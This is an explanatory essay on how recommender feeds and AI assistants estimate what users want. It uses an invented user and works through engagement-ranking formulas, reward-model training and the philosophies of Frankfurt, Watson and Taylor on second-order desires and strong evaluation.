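# Can an AI serve what people really want? Weighing desires by the values behind them

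## What a system can learn about what a person wants

Recommender systems and AI assistants both act on estimates of what their users want. A recommender selects and orders the items a user sees, such as the posts in a social media feed. An assistant answers requests in ordinary language and, increasingly, carries out tasks. Neither can observe what people want directly, so engineers estimate it from clicks, viewing time, ratings and typed requests. That evidence often conflicts because people often act on desires they do not endorse, so a system meant to give people what they want has to favour some of their wants over others. Philosophers disagree about which to favour. Harry Frankfurt's view depends on which desires a person wants to have, and Charles Taylor's on which desires matter more than others. Computer scientists faced the problem in the 1960s, when Warren Teitelman argued that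 software should correct what users typed into what they had meant. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) recounts critics' reply that his programs did what Teitelman himself would have meant.

Ana is an invented person who uses both kinds of system. Most evenings she watches an hour of short clips on her phone, and the next morning she says she wishes she had not. She is also taking a Portuguese course and wants to finish it. When the exercises are due, she pastes them into an AI assistant and asks it to do them.

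Ana's behaviour is one kind of evidence about what she wants. A *revealed preference* is a preference that an observer infers from what a person chooses or does, and by that measure Ana prefers clips to Portuguese at nine in the evening. What she says at the time, "do these exercises for me", is a second kind of evidence, and what she says on reflection over breakfast the next morning is a third. Both of these are *stated preferences*, which an observer infers from what a person says when asked. A designer can't tell from that label alone whether Ana was tired or rested when she spoke, and most of the difficulty comes from that difference.

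Other terms describe the wants behind the evidence. A *momentary desire* is a want that a person has and may act on now, whatever she thinks of it on reflection. Ana's wish for one more clip is a momentary desire, and so, probably, is her wish to be rid of the exercises. A *second-order desire* is a desire about one's own desires, and Ana would have one if she wanted to stop craving the clips. Her breakfast remark does not show that she does, because she may wish only that she had gone to bed earlier and be happy to go on liking clips. An *idealised preference* is what a person would want under better conditions. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the person has full information and time to deliberate clearly and rationally. Nobody has recorded an idealised preference, so a system can only estimate one from the other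 evidence.

Even Ana's wish to finish the course, the plainest item on the list, is ambiguous. An assistant that does her exercises helps her if she wants the certificate, but hinders her if she wants to speak Portuguese.

### How a recommender scores a clip

Ana's app has far more clips than she could ever watch. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced together the usual procedure from company posts, academic papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. Automated filters first remove prohibited items. A fast, rough selection then cuts what remains, potentially millions of items, to 500 or so, a ranking model scores each of those for the particular user, and a last step reshuffles the top of the list for variety. The score is a weighted sum. The model predicts how likely Ana is to like, comment on or share the item and how long she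 will look at it, and the platform multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and subtracts penalties for items that are probably, say, clickbait. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical paper on recommenders and authenticity, reproduces their simplified example with numbers:

Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

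Pr stands for a probability between 0 and 1, and dwell time is how long a user looks at the item. For example, the app might be choosing between a clip of a kitchen disaster and a short lesson on Portuguese verbs. The predictions below are invented, and dwell time is in minutes, though the formula doesn't specify a unit.

| Item | Like | Comment | Share | Dwell time | Clickbait | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
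| Kitchen clip | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.56 |
| Verb lesson | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.03 |

The clip ranks first, mostly because Ana will look at it for longer. If the weight on clickbait is raised from 10 to 16, the clip's score falls to 0.96 and the lesson ranks first, even though the predictions about Ana are the same. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of the ranking system at X (formerly Twitter), likewise treats predictions as forecasts of how users will react and weights as the platform's judgement of how much each reaction is worth. So even a feed that ranks by engagement (recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes and viewing time) reflects somebody's decision about which of Ana's reactions count.

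X has published its actual weights. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), a Russian trade-press report on the August 2026 release, lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a link, −43.2 for tapping "not interested" and −234 for reporting the post. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability of an action, not a count of actions, so one report does not cancel 468 likes. The chance of a report is on average more than a thousand times smaller than the chance of a like, and with a small weight it would have no effect. Part of each weight therefore corrects for how rare the action is, which complicates the division between forecast and judgement. The August figures put the reply weight at 5, down from 13.5. X may have changed its mind about the worth of replies, but it had also replaced its prediction model in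 January, and a new model may need different multipliers.

Platforms weigh Ana's hour of viewing differently. Thorburn and colleagues say TikTok prioritizes retention and time in the app. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of X's code, reports that each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004 to a post's score. If that is right, thirty predicted seconds would add 0.12, as much as a 24 percent chance of a like.

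Platforms have a practical reason to rank feeds by engagement. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) points to experiments in which users with engagement-ranked feeds returned more and spent more time than users with unranked ones. This is decent evidence that people return to such feeds, but Ana returns too and regrets it at breakfast, so retention doesn't fully show what she wants.

The signal reflects her momentary desire to watch, or something close to it. Brown shows that even this link is loose. He imagines scrolling past one video and stopping at another for twelve seconds, and lists six explanations that would leave the same record. He may enjoy such videos and want more of them. The video may have caught his eye even though he has no preference between the two. It may have caught his eye even though he thinks it a waste of time and would rather have seen the one he skipped, or thinks both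 are a waste and wants something else. He may have hated every second. Or his spouse may have started talking and he wasn't watching at all.

Brown concludes that current recommenders work against their users' second-order desires by design, which is a little too strong. More data will rule out some of the six possibilities. For example, a spouse starting to talk can't plausibly explain the same pattern in every clip for an hour, most nights of the week. Behaviour can also show what a person wants on reflection. Ana could set a time limit on the app, as 78 percent of participants did in a phone experiment that Brown himself cites, and the limit would be recorded just as her viewing is. A narrower objection is harder to answer. If Ana watches for an hour each evening, another year of viewing records will not show whether she loves those evenings or regrets them. The "not interested" button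 won't help much either, because it is for rejecting clips, and Ana is interested in the clips.

The verb lesson is also at a disadvantage because the predictions about Ana are based partly on what users with similar histories did with similar items. If people who watch as many clips as she does tend to skip lessons, the prediction for her lesson will start low, whatever she hopes to become.

### How an assistant learns from ratings

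An assistant starts as a language model that continues text, and developers then adjust it towards answers that people rate highly. In the standard procedure, raters read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. From many such comparisons the developers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r, so that the gap between two scores predicts the raters' choice:

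P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, raters should be equally likely to prefer either one. If answer A scores one point higher, they should prefer it about 73 percent of the time. The developers then train the assistant to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. They also train it in other ways, such as rewarding code that passes its tests and using other models as raters.

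Suppose raters see Ana's request to translate ten sentences into Portuguese for her course. One answer translates all ten correctly. Another works through two and gives hints for the rest. Raters who go by what the request asks for will probably choose the first, and an assistant that learns from them will do Ana's homework. The rating is a stated preference, but it is a stranger's, and it concerns the answer rather than its effects, since the raters never find out whether Ana can order a meal in Lisbon next summer. If the developer also collects a thumbs-up from Ana, that preference is at least her own, though she gives it when she is relieved to have the exercises done.

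Gabriel and colleagues warn developers against relying on preferences or intentions alone, because what a user prefers may differ from what is good for her, and what raters prefer may differ from what is good for society. They also note that developers already limit deference to users when they train models to respect rules. A developer could go further and tell raters to favour answers that teach. The assistant would then tutor everyone who pastes in an exercise, including a teacher who only needs an answer key. The instructions to raters work much like the weights in a feed, since someone at the company decides for all users what counts as a good answer.

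The assistant has one advantage over the feed, whose scoring formula has no term for a person's stated reasons. Ana can tell the assistant that she is learning Portuguese because she wants to speak it, and it can ask her whether she would like the answers or some help.

### Asking Ana directly

If behaviour cannot distinguish the two Anas, the obvious remedy is to ask her. Lyngs and colleagues explore this idea in a comic dialogue among executives of a fictional technology company who need to measure what users really want. One executive would keep measuring engagement but correct for addiction by occasionally asking users to rate, from 1 to 10, how far they are doing what they most want to do at that moment. A colleague objects that people often regret what they wanted at the time. He would have users look back over a timeline of their activities and rate how closely each one matched what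 their ideal self would do. The company would then steer users so as to reduce their regret.

Ana might answer the two questions differently about the same hour. At half past nine, with a clip playing, she might give it an 8, and at breakfast a 3. A designer who averages the two gets 5.5 but no better idea of what she wants, and one who uses a single answer has to justify choosing it. The breakfast answer is attractive because she gives it when she is calmer and can consider the whole evening. But a third executive in the dialogue calls regret an imperfect guide, because nobody knows how much they would have regretted the alternative. At breakfast, Ana compares a real hour of clips with an imagined hour of study in which she wasn't tired and learned the verbs. She has never had to report on the study evenings she would actually have had instead.

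How and when a system asks can also change the answer. Lyngs and colleagues point out that people choose differently when a designer presents the options as losses instead of gains, and that their choices also vary with the time of day. "Would you like your evenings back?" and "Would you give up your hour of rest?" describe the same change to Ana's feed, and she could honestly say yes to the first and no to the second. Brown, who thinks recommenders can hardly avoid asking their users, accepts the stronger finding from psychology that people construct some preferences only when someone elicits them.

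### Three questions about Ana

If Ana came to prefer verbs to clips only when she answered a survey, there may have been no fact about what she really wanted for the app to discover the night before. But if she had that preference all along and the clips only distracted her from it, the app was wrong every evening.

There might be a fact about what Ana really wants that leaves no trace a system could use. Lyngs and colleagues give the example of a smoker who keeps trying to quit and failing. A model that treats people's choices as nearly optimal, with some random error, may infer that he truly prefers to smoke, and each further cigarette strengthens that inference. Ana's viewing history could mislead a recommender in the same way. Her conversations with an assistant contain more evidence of what she wants, but also more remarks she would take back the next day.

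An app might correctly learn that Ana would rather study and still have no right to hide the clips. One of the fictional executives thinks it is disrespectful to override someone's present desires for the sake of an inferred ideal, and many real users would agree. Ana could give the app permission herself by setting a limit on Sunday for the week ahead. If the company moved the lessons to the top without asking her, she might have good reason to complain, even if the feed were the same as the one her own limit would have produced.

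## Frankfurt's view: serve the desires a person wants to have

Suppose that on Sunday Ana sets her app to stop after twenty minutes a night. On Tuesday she reaches the limit in the middle of a clip and wants to keep watching. The app cannot satisfy both desires. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a reason to favor the Sunday desire. On Tuesday Ana wants another clip, but on Sunday she wanted her desire for clips to stop controlling her evenings, which is a desire about another desire. Frankfurt developed this distinction in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), an essay about free will and what distinguishes persons from other creatures.

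Frankfurt calls a desire to do or not to do something a *first-order desire*. Animals have these, but people also have second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires. These need not affect what people do. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave the drug so that he can understand his patients, yet have no wish to take it. Frankfurt reserves the term *second-order volition* for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. For example, a man might want his desire to concentrate on his work, rather than any other desire, to guide what he does. To want this, he must already have the desire to concentrate, but sometimes a different desire moves him instead.

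A recommender could easily confuse the doctor's kind of wish with the worker's. If Ana were a journalist writing about compulsive scrolling, she might ask for the most gripping feed available so she could feel its pull, while hoping to put the phone down after five minutes.

### Three addicts

Frankfurt illustrates the theory with three drug addicts who have the same physical addiction and cannot resist it. The unwilling addict hates his craving and tries everything he can to beat it. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, but he has a second-order volition that the desire to abstain should win. When he gives in, he can intelligibly say that a force other than his own made him do it, even though the craving is his. The *wanton*, as Frankfurt calls him, may have the same two desires but has no view about which should win. He can be clever about getting his next dose, but he never asks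 whether he wants to act on the craving. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive it if it began to fade. Frankfurt thinks he takes the drug of his own free will, because he wants to act on the desire that moves him. His will is still not free because, as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon points out, it is only a coincidence that he wants to act on that desire.

Three versions of Ana could fit the same pattern, each with an hour of clips a night in her viewing history. Frankfurt's theory suggests that an AI should serve the desire a person wants to act on. He didn't propose this rule himself, since his subject was freedom and responsibility. An app that followed it would hold the unwilling Ana to her limit. It would keep showing clips to the willing Ana, who wouldn't discover that she couldn't stop unless she changed her mind and tried. The wanton Ana has no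 second-order volition to serve, so the app would need some other principle for her. Her case isn't rare, because Frankfurt allows that adults sometimes act wantonly, and few people have considered whether they want to act on a desire to watch kitchen disasters.

The rule is attractive because the standard comes from Ana, so the designer doesn't have to think Portuguese is better than clips. But Frankfurt adds in a footnote that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously, without any moral purpose and with hardly any thought. That is acceptable in a theory about what makes a will a person's own, but volitions formed this way are a weaker basis for deciding which of Ana's desires a machine should obey.

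Brown builds Frankfurt's idea into an account of authenticity, or being true to oneself. One dimension of authenticity is *volitional alignment*, which a person has when she acts on desires she endorses on reflection. His example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to turn up every day, but deep down she wants to paint, and Brown thinks she would have to quit and try painting to live authentically. A second dimension is *self-understanding*. The lawyer can't follow the desires she endorses until she has worked out what they are, and a colleague might help her begin by asking whether she had always seen herself in law. A person can do well on one dimension and badly on the other.

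In Brown's view, Ana could break her limit every night for five years and still not be acting as herself, because who she is depends on the desires she endorses, including those she never manages to act on. This is plausible for a smoker who has tried to quit eleven times, but less so for a man who says every January that he wants to be moved by a love of opera and has never bought a ticket.

### Why should the second-order desire win?

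In *Free Agency*, Gary Watson (1975) objected that a second-order volition is itself only a desire, so adding one to a conflict just adds another competing desire. Suppose Ana wants to act on her desire to study but also wants to be an easygoing person who does whatever she feels like in the evenings. Both are desires about her desires, and they conflict. If she doesn't care which of them wins, she is a wanton about her second-order desires. She could settle the conflict with a third-order desire about which should prevail, but that desire would need backing too, and there is no obvious level at which to stop.

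Frankfurt saw this difficulty. He concedes in the 1971 essay that there is no theoretical limit to the number of levels, and that only common sense and fatigue keep people from forming ever higher desires. But he thinks a person can stop without being arbitrary if she identifies *decisively* with one of her first-order desires. Someone who wants, without reservation, to act on her desire to work has already settled whether she wants to want that. Watson finds this reply lame. If a decisive commitment is only a refusal to go up another level, the stopping point is arbitrary. If it is more than that, the levels are unnecessary, because a person could commit herself directly to a course of action. The philosopher Adrian Piper adds that nobody can just decide that no questions remain. If Ana has overlooked something about her plan to study, she will still have overlooked it after she makes up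 her mind.

Frankfurt accepted part of the criticism. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), he called his earlier notion of decisive commitment "terribly obscure", as Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, and explained it by comparison with arithmetic. Someone who has added up a column of figures can keep checking the answer, but he can reasonably stop once he is confident that another check would give the same result. Similarly, a commitment is *wholehearted* when a person makes it believing that further accurate inquiry would not change her mind. Frankfurt weakened the requirement in *The Faintest Passion* (1992), where she need only be satisfied with her higher-order desire, in the sense that she has no interest in changing it.

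Peeters thinks that these replies stop the regress but fail to explain what makes someone a person. He is right that they stop it, because a person who has no remaining doubts doesn't need an endless series of desires. If she has stopped because she expects the same answer again, Piper's complaint is also much weaker. But confidence about a sum is worth something because the sum has a correct answer that checking tends to find. If there is also a correct answer about what is worth spending Ana's evening on, that answer gives her second-order desire its authority, and the fact that the desire is second-order adds nothing. If there is no such answer, her confidence shows only that she has stopped wondering, which people also do when they are tired or flattered.

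A system would have trouble recognising wholeheartedness in any case. In course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, the lecturer quotes Frankfurt's remark that it may not be apparent whether a decision is as wholehearted as the person intends. The lecturer adds that a series of such decisions may be inconsistent. Ana might side with study over clips, clips over seeing friends, and friends over study. A system that served the desire she sided with in each pair would keep switching between the three.

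### Watson's alternative: values and motives

Watson agrees with Frankfurt that people can be at odds with their own desires, but he explains this by distinguishing wanting something from *valuing* it, which means judging it good or worth doing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face even though he sees no value in doing so, not even a little that other considerations outweigh. A person's *valuational system* contains the considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, lead her to judge what she should do, all things considered. Her *motivational system* contains whatever moves her to act. She acts freely when her judgements determine her actions. The two systems must overlap a good deal, because if something never moved her at all, she would hardly count as valuing it, just as the man with no opera tickets doesn't count as valuing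 opera much.

Valuing doesn't require second-order desires, because people value courses of action. When Ana signed up for Portuguese, she probably didn't inspect her desires and choose one to act on. She thought it would be worth being able to talk to people in Lisbon, and any wish to act on her desire to study came later. Brown's lawyer fits this description better than Frankfurt's. Her desire to paint is first-order, and it outranks her wish to please her parents because she thinks a life she has chosen for herself is a better one. Brown blurs the difference when he calls wanting to become a manager a second-order desire, since it is a desire about a job rather than about another desire.

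Watson can also explain why a person's values don't need endless backing. Ana can reject any one of her values, but only by relying on others, and if she rejected them all at once she would have no point of view left to judge from. This is a better reason to stop asking for further backing than decisiveness is, but it shows only that she needs some values to judge from, and the ones she has may still be wrong.

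An AI that followed Watson would try to serve what Ana judges worth doing. It would not have to favour duty over pleasure, because Watson stresses that people value some activities only because they have appetites for them. Most people would feel they had lost something if they never got hungry again and lived on tasteless capsules, and Ana may value a laugh at the end of the day in much the same way. The AI would not have to believe everything she said, either. Some desires affect a person's judgement while they last, so Watson identifies her values with the principles and ends she would state in a calm moment, without deceiving herself. This is a reason to trust the rating Ana gives at breakfast over the one she gives while a clip is playing.

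Watson later conceded, in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), that people can freely do something other than what they value most. Ana might think studying is a better use of the hour, watch the clips anyway and not regret it. Charles Taylor's account of strong evaluation, in which a person judges desires as higher or lower in worth, also has to allow for choices like hers.

### When someone else has imposed the second-order desire

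Most readers would back the unwilling addict's second-order desire even without a theory, because the drug is bad for him. Tomás, another invented person, has loved dancing since he was small. His father taught him that it was shameful in a man, and Tomás believes it. At night he watches dance videos, hates himself for it and sets his app to block them. In Frankfurt's terms he is just like the unwilling addict, because he struggles against a desire and has a second-order volition that it should lose. An app that served the second-order desire would block the videos and so reinforce the shame his father taught him.

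Watson's distinction would help if Tomás no longer agreed with his father, but he does agree. Someone with a puritan upbringing may feel guilty about sex while judging it thoroughly worthwhile, and Watson treats that guilt as a residue of the upbringing rather than as one of the person's values. Watson also describes a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees no loss in forgoing them. By Watson's account, that man's values do condemn his desires. In his introduction to *Free Will* (1982), an anthology that reprints both essays, Watson asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World* might have the wills they want. He raises this as an objection to Frankfurt and admits that it also applies to his own view.

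A company could exploit this weakness by making Ana happy with her feed rather than improving it, for example by mixing in clips about the joys of doing nothing. Her second-order desires would then agree with her viewing, and by Frankfurt's test the app would be serving her. But Frankfurt's view of responsibility would not excuse the company. He thinks that if somebody deliberately turns another person into a willing addict, both may be fully responsible for the drug-taking. He compares them to two people who flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment, each of whom is fully responsible for turning it on.

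One remedy is to ask how a person came by her second-order desire. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) contrasts philosophers who answer the regress by looking at the structure of a person's desires, such as Frankfurt and Michael Bratman, with those who look at the procedure that produced them, such as Gerald Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele. Tomás's history does seem relevant, since his father taught him as a child to be ashamed. But parents also teach children to be kind and to finish what they start, long before the children can assess the advice, and Ana may have got her determination to finish the course from her mother. If a system discounted every desire learned this way, it would have few left to serve.

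Brown's second dimension, self-understanding, is more helpful here because Tomás may come to see dancing differently. Brown imagines Hao, a bisexual man in a long marriage to a woman, whose attraction to men now plays little part in his life. Hao notices that much of his feed is aimed at LGBTQ+ users and begins to wonder what that side of him means. If the feed had followed only the desires he already endorsed, he might never have asked. Brown accepts that user control can hinder such discoveries. He suggests that a system could tell users which content they often engage with and ask whether they would like more of it. For Tomás, this would be better than silently obeying the block or secretly getting round it, though a question about dancing could be awkward on a phone he shares with his father.

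The system could also mislead Tomás by wrongly telling him that he is a dancer at heart. In a similar example from Brown, Farah thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim but sees conservative religious content because of where she lives. From this she wrongly concludes that she has been behaving like a conservative, and she cuts down contact with her relatives.

Philosophers usually discuss this problem through Huckleberry Finn, who behaves better than his principles. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck travels with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes that helping a runaway is stealing from the owner, and his conscience bothers him until he resolves to turn Jim in. When two men hunting for runaways give him the chance, he can't do it and tricks them into leaving. Afterwards he thinks he was weak. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, in *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self* (1999), argue that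 he deserves credit. That is hard to explain if his real self consists of the desires he endorses or the principles he would state, because his sympathy for Jim would then be an outside force, like the addict's craving. They look instead at how deep the beliefs and desires behind an action are and how well they fit the rest of the person, and Huck's sympathy fits his friendship with Jim.

Readers may count the sympathy as Huck's own only because they approve of it, and experiments on the "true self" suggest that people do reason this way. But Arpaly and Schroeder apply their test to blame as well, so if a man endorses kindness but is deeply and consistently cruel, they count his cruelty as his own too. Frankfurt's defenders have a better reply. They can say that Huck isn't wholehearted, since he admits to himself that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up. But in that case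 Frankfurt's theory doesn't settle what Huck really wants, and a system that had to act at that moment would need another way to decide.

Later in the novel, Huck writes to Jim's owner to say where Jim is, feels cleansed of sin, and then tears up the letter. An assistant that always sided with the second-order desire would have sent it. But no assistant should send that letter, whatever Huck wants, because of what would happen to Jim. Tomás's case is a better test of the rule because nobody else gets hurt if he watches people dance, and the rule fails there too.

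A system would do better to treat a second-order desire as strong evidence, but let other evidence outweigh it. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that AI researchers need to take account of people's preferences about their own preferences, which they call meta-preferences, but add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference. *It's Easy Being Free*, a paper on theories like Frankfurt's, argues that revising the second-order desire may be the most rational way to resolve a conflict between the two. Ana might find after a month that the clips were the only part of the day she enjoyed, and decide that she had been too hard on herself. An app can hold her to her limit on Tuesday night and still ask her the following Sunday whether she wants to keep it.

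## Taylor's view: some desires matter more than others

When Ana decides on Sunday whether to keep her limit, she probably asks herself whether the course matters more than the clips, not which of her desires is about another desire. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor made judgements of this kind central to his account of what a person is. He thinks a desire's *significance*, or how much it matters to someone's life, is different from its strength, and that people can be wrong about how significant their desires are. If he is right, an AI meant to give people what they want has to estimate how much each desire matters as well as how strongly they feel it.

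Taylor developed the view in two essays. *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1985), first published in 1979, is about political freedom. *What Is Human Agency?* (1985) is about how people judge their own desires.

### The argument about freedom

Taylor was replying to his mentor Isaiah Berlin, who in 1958 had distinguished two ideas of liberty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) explains them with the example of a smoker driving to reach a tobacco shop before it closes. Nobody is blocking her way, so she has *negative liberty*, or freedom from interference. But her craving is about to make her miss a train to an appointment she cares about, so she lacks *positive liberty*, or control over her own life.

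Taylor's target is the simplest negative view, on which only outside obstacles make a person less free. His argument against it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Counting the options open to people doesn't show how free they are.
2. To compare restrictions, we have to judge the significance of the purposes they block.
3. Feelings such as fear and spite can also block a person's significant purposes.
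4. A person can be wrong about which of her desires and purposes are significant.
5. Therefore she is not the final authority on whether she is free.

Taylor compares a new traffic light with a ban on his religion. If the council puts a light at a junction near his home, he has to stop where he used to drive on, but he would hardly call this a loss of liberty. He would certainly call the ban one, even if he had spent less time at worship than he now spends at red lights. He then imagines someone defending communist Albania, which had abolished religion, as a freer country than Britain. London has more traffic lights than Tirana, drivers meet them every day, and few Londoners worship in public more than once a week, so a simple count would find more blocked acts in Britain.

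Berlin could have accepted Taylor's demand for a background idea of what is significant, although *Charles Taylor on Ethics and Liberty* (Barry, 2019) treats it as a point against him. In a footnote to his essay, Berlin says that a person's freedom depends partly on how important the available options are in her plan of life. The European Liberal Forum's *Two Concepts of Liberty by Isaiah Berlin* (2023) also quotes his remark that the average Swede is "a good deal freer" than the average Spaniard or Albanian.

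The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how philosophers who prefer to count can also handle the Albania example, by counting combinations of actions instead of single actions. If the penalty for praying in public is ten years in prison, the law rules out every combination of a public prayer today with ten years of ordinary life, whereas a red light delays a driver by a minute. A fairer test of Taylor's point would compare two rules that impose equal delays, such as one that makes people wait at a junction for a minute and one that makes them interrupt their prayers for a minute. The second still seems worse, and it is hard to see how counting could explain why.

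Taylor next looks at obstacles inside a person. The RSA's *Broken Britain unhappy Britain Charles Taylor to the rescue* (2011) uses his essay to ask whether people have misunderstood freedom by focusing on external constraints and neglecting internal ones. Someone might have an irrational fear of public speaking that keeps him out of a career he would love, or be too attached to his comforts to join an expedition over the Andes. Spiteful remarks can ruin a relationship that the speaker values. Although the spite is the speaker's own feeling, Taylor calls it an obstacle because the speaker could lose it without losing anything of who he is. By the same test, Ana's taste for clips resembles the spite if she would be glad to wake up without it, but not if she would miss laughing at kitchen disasters.

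Defenders of negative liberty could accept inner obstacles too. Some already allow that a phobia can make a person less free, at least if somebody else caused it. Their list of obstacles would be longer, but they could still let Ana say which of her purposes matter.

The premise that a person can be wrong about this matters most, because it rules out that compromise. Taylor supports it by arguing that some feelings can be mistaken. An itch can't be, because it isn't about anything, but a man who is afraid of an audience takes the audience to be dangerous, and it may not be. People sometimes notice such mistakes in themselves, as the spiteful man does when he sees that his friend has done nothing to deserve the remark. In a passage Askland quotes in *Charles Taylor Against The Negative Sense Of Freedom*, Taylor then asks how we could rule out in principle that there are other mistakes a person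 hasn't noticed. He argues that if Ana could never be wrong about what she really wants, there would be nothing for her to be right about either.

Taylor is surely right that Ana can make some mistakes of this kind. She might believe the course matters to her because she wants to live in Lisbon, when she is really trying to impress her sister. She could recognize this mistake by her own standards, perhaps by noticing that she loses interest whenever her sister is away. But his extreme cases are the cult leader Charles Manson and Andreas Baader, a founder of the West German terrorist group the Red Army Faction. Both had a firm sense of purpose, and Taylor wants to say the purposes themselves were badly mistaken. Ana's mistake doesn't show that Manson made one, because what he did may have been right by his own standards.

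The conclusion is also ambiguous, because "final authority" can mean either that someone can't be wrong or that they have the last word. A tennis umpire has the last word on whether a ball was in, even when the call is wrong. Taylor shows that Ana can be wrong, but we still don't know from this who, if anyone, knows better, and it doesn't by itself give anyone else the right to overrule her.

Askland instead replies that negative liberty never made the individual the final judge, because the law of defamation, for instance, applies a community's standards to what a person says. This is true but doesn't answer Taylor, since a defamation court judges what Ana does to other people, not whether her evenings serve her purposes. Askland's other objection is better. If every political freedom depends on self-realisation, even the right to vote becomes doubtful whenever voters may be deceiving themselves.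 It seems wiser to separate the question of whether Ana is free from the question of how she uses her freedom. She should be able to turn off her feed whether or not she would do anything significant with the time.

### Weak and strong evaluation

Taylor's second essay starts from Frankfurt's idea that people evaluate their own desires, and distinguishes two ways of doing it. In *weak evaluation*, a person sorts out which desires to satisfy, and wanting something is enough to make it good. Taylor's example is someone who is hungry now but puts off lunch so that he can have a swim as well. He has nothing against eating early, and if the pool were open now, he would happily eat and swim right away.

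In *strong evaluation*, a person judges some desires to be higher or more worthwhile than others, and wanting something is not enough to justify choosing it. Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, gives the example of a man eating ice cream on a beach who sees a child drowning. He could choose between vanilla and strawberry by what he felt like, but he doesn't treat the rescue that way. If he stopped caring about drowning children, he couldn't excuse himself by saying he wasn't in the mood.

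Taylor calls someone who evaluates only weakly a *simple weigher*. Such a person can still make long-term plans, compare consequences and give up a small pleasure for a larger one. But if asked why he prefers one thing to another, he can only say, in the end, that it appeals to him more.

The same decision can involve either kind of evaluation. Taylor describes a man who wants to stop eating so many rich desserts. He may find the habit degrading and want to be someone with more self-control. Or he may reason that cake raises his cholesterol and stops him enjoying other things, so it isn't worth it. Ana could say that the clips leave her too tired to do well in the course, or that she doesn't want to be someone who spends her evenings like this. If a pill removed the tiredness, her first objection would disappear, but the second would remain.

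Ana could have a second-order desire in either case. She might wish she didn't crave the clips merely because the craving is inconvenient, which would be a weak evaluation. Strong evaluation also covers more than desires. Meijer lists values, emotions, characters and ways of life among the things people judge as more or less worthy. This breadth makes strong evaluation closer to Watson's idea of valuing, but a person can value a good meal, in Watson's sense, without thinking it noble.

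People often can't say at first why something matters to them, and Taylor thinks that putting it into words partly changes it. The man with the desserts may begin with a vague unease. If he then describes his habit as a lack of dignity, he will feel ashamed when he reaches for the cake, whereas he may feel only worried if he describes it as a health risk. Ana might say at breakfast that she wastes her evenings, or that she is exhausted and the clips are how she rests. The description she settles on may affect how she feels that night. Taylor thinks some descriptions fit her situation better than others and some are self-deceiving, so she can't just make up any description she likes.

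This complicates attempts to measure significance, including the interviews about values that some AI researchers conduct. Ana may have had no settled view of her evenings before somebody asked, whereas a patient whose blood pressure rises when a doctor measures it already had a blood pressure. Taylor adds that people have no fixed standard against which to re-examine their deepest evaluations, though Middelkoop thinks Taylor's paper doesn't adequately defend this claim. Even without it, a designer has reason to be cautious about Ana's first answer. An answer she still accepts a month later, after hearing other ways of describing the same evenings, would be better evidence.

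### Turning significance into a number

Taylor doesn't offer a formula, but a designer who agreed with him would need some way to use significance in a system. The simplest is *values-weighting*, which counts each desire by its significance to the person as well as by its strength:

Score of an option = the sum, over the desires it satisfies, of weight × strength

Suppose that at nine in the evening Ana's desire for clips has a strength of 8 and her desire to work on the course has a strength of 5. The clips have a weight of 1, and the designer has to choose a weight for the course.

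| Weight on the course | Score for clips | Score for course | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | Clips |
| 1.5 | 8 | 7.5 | Clips |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | Course |

The result changes when the weight passes 1.6 (8 divided by 5). A designer who gives the course a weight of 1.5 will show Ana the clips, and one who gives it a weight of 2 will show her the verbs. Nobody has observed either number. Ana can say that the course matters more, and she may well be right, but the designer learns from this only that the weight is above 1.

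Her behaviour doesn't determine the weight. If the designer assumes that her choices reflect what matters to her, watching clips on Tuesday implies a weight below 1.6, but setting a limit on Sunday to protect her study time implies one above 1.6. The designer could estimate the weight from just one of these choices, but the weight was supposed to help decide which choice to trust.

The strength ratings cause problems too. Suppose Ana rates her desires on a scale that starts two points higher, so the clips get 10 and the course gets 7. Her desires haven't changed, but with a weight of 1.5 the course now scores 10.5, higher than the clips. Multiplication makes sense only if zero means no desire at all and 8 means twice as much as 4, and there is no guarantee that Ana uses a survey's numbers this way. She may also have considered the course's importance when she gave it a 5, in which case the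 weight would count that importance twice.

Values-weighting still gives a clear answer when the desire for the course is both stronger and more significant. That desire outweighs the other at any weight above 1, so the designer doesn't need to know the exact figure. The figure matters when the stronger desire is the less significant one, as it was on the evenings when Ana needed help.

### Ranking kinds of desire

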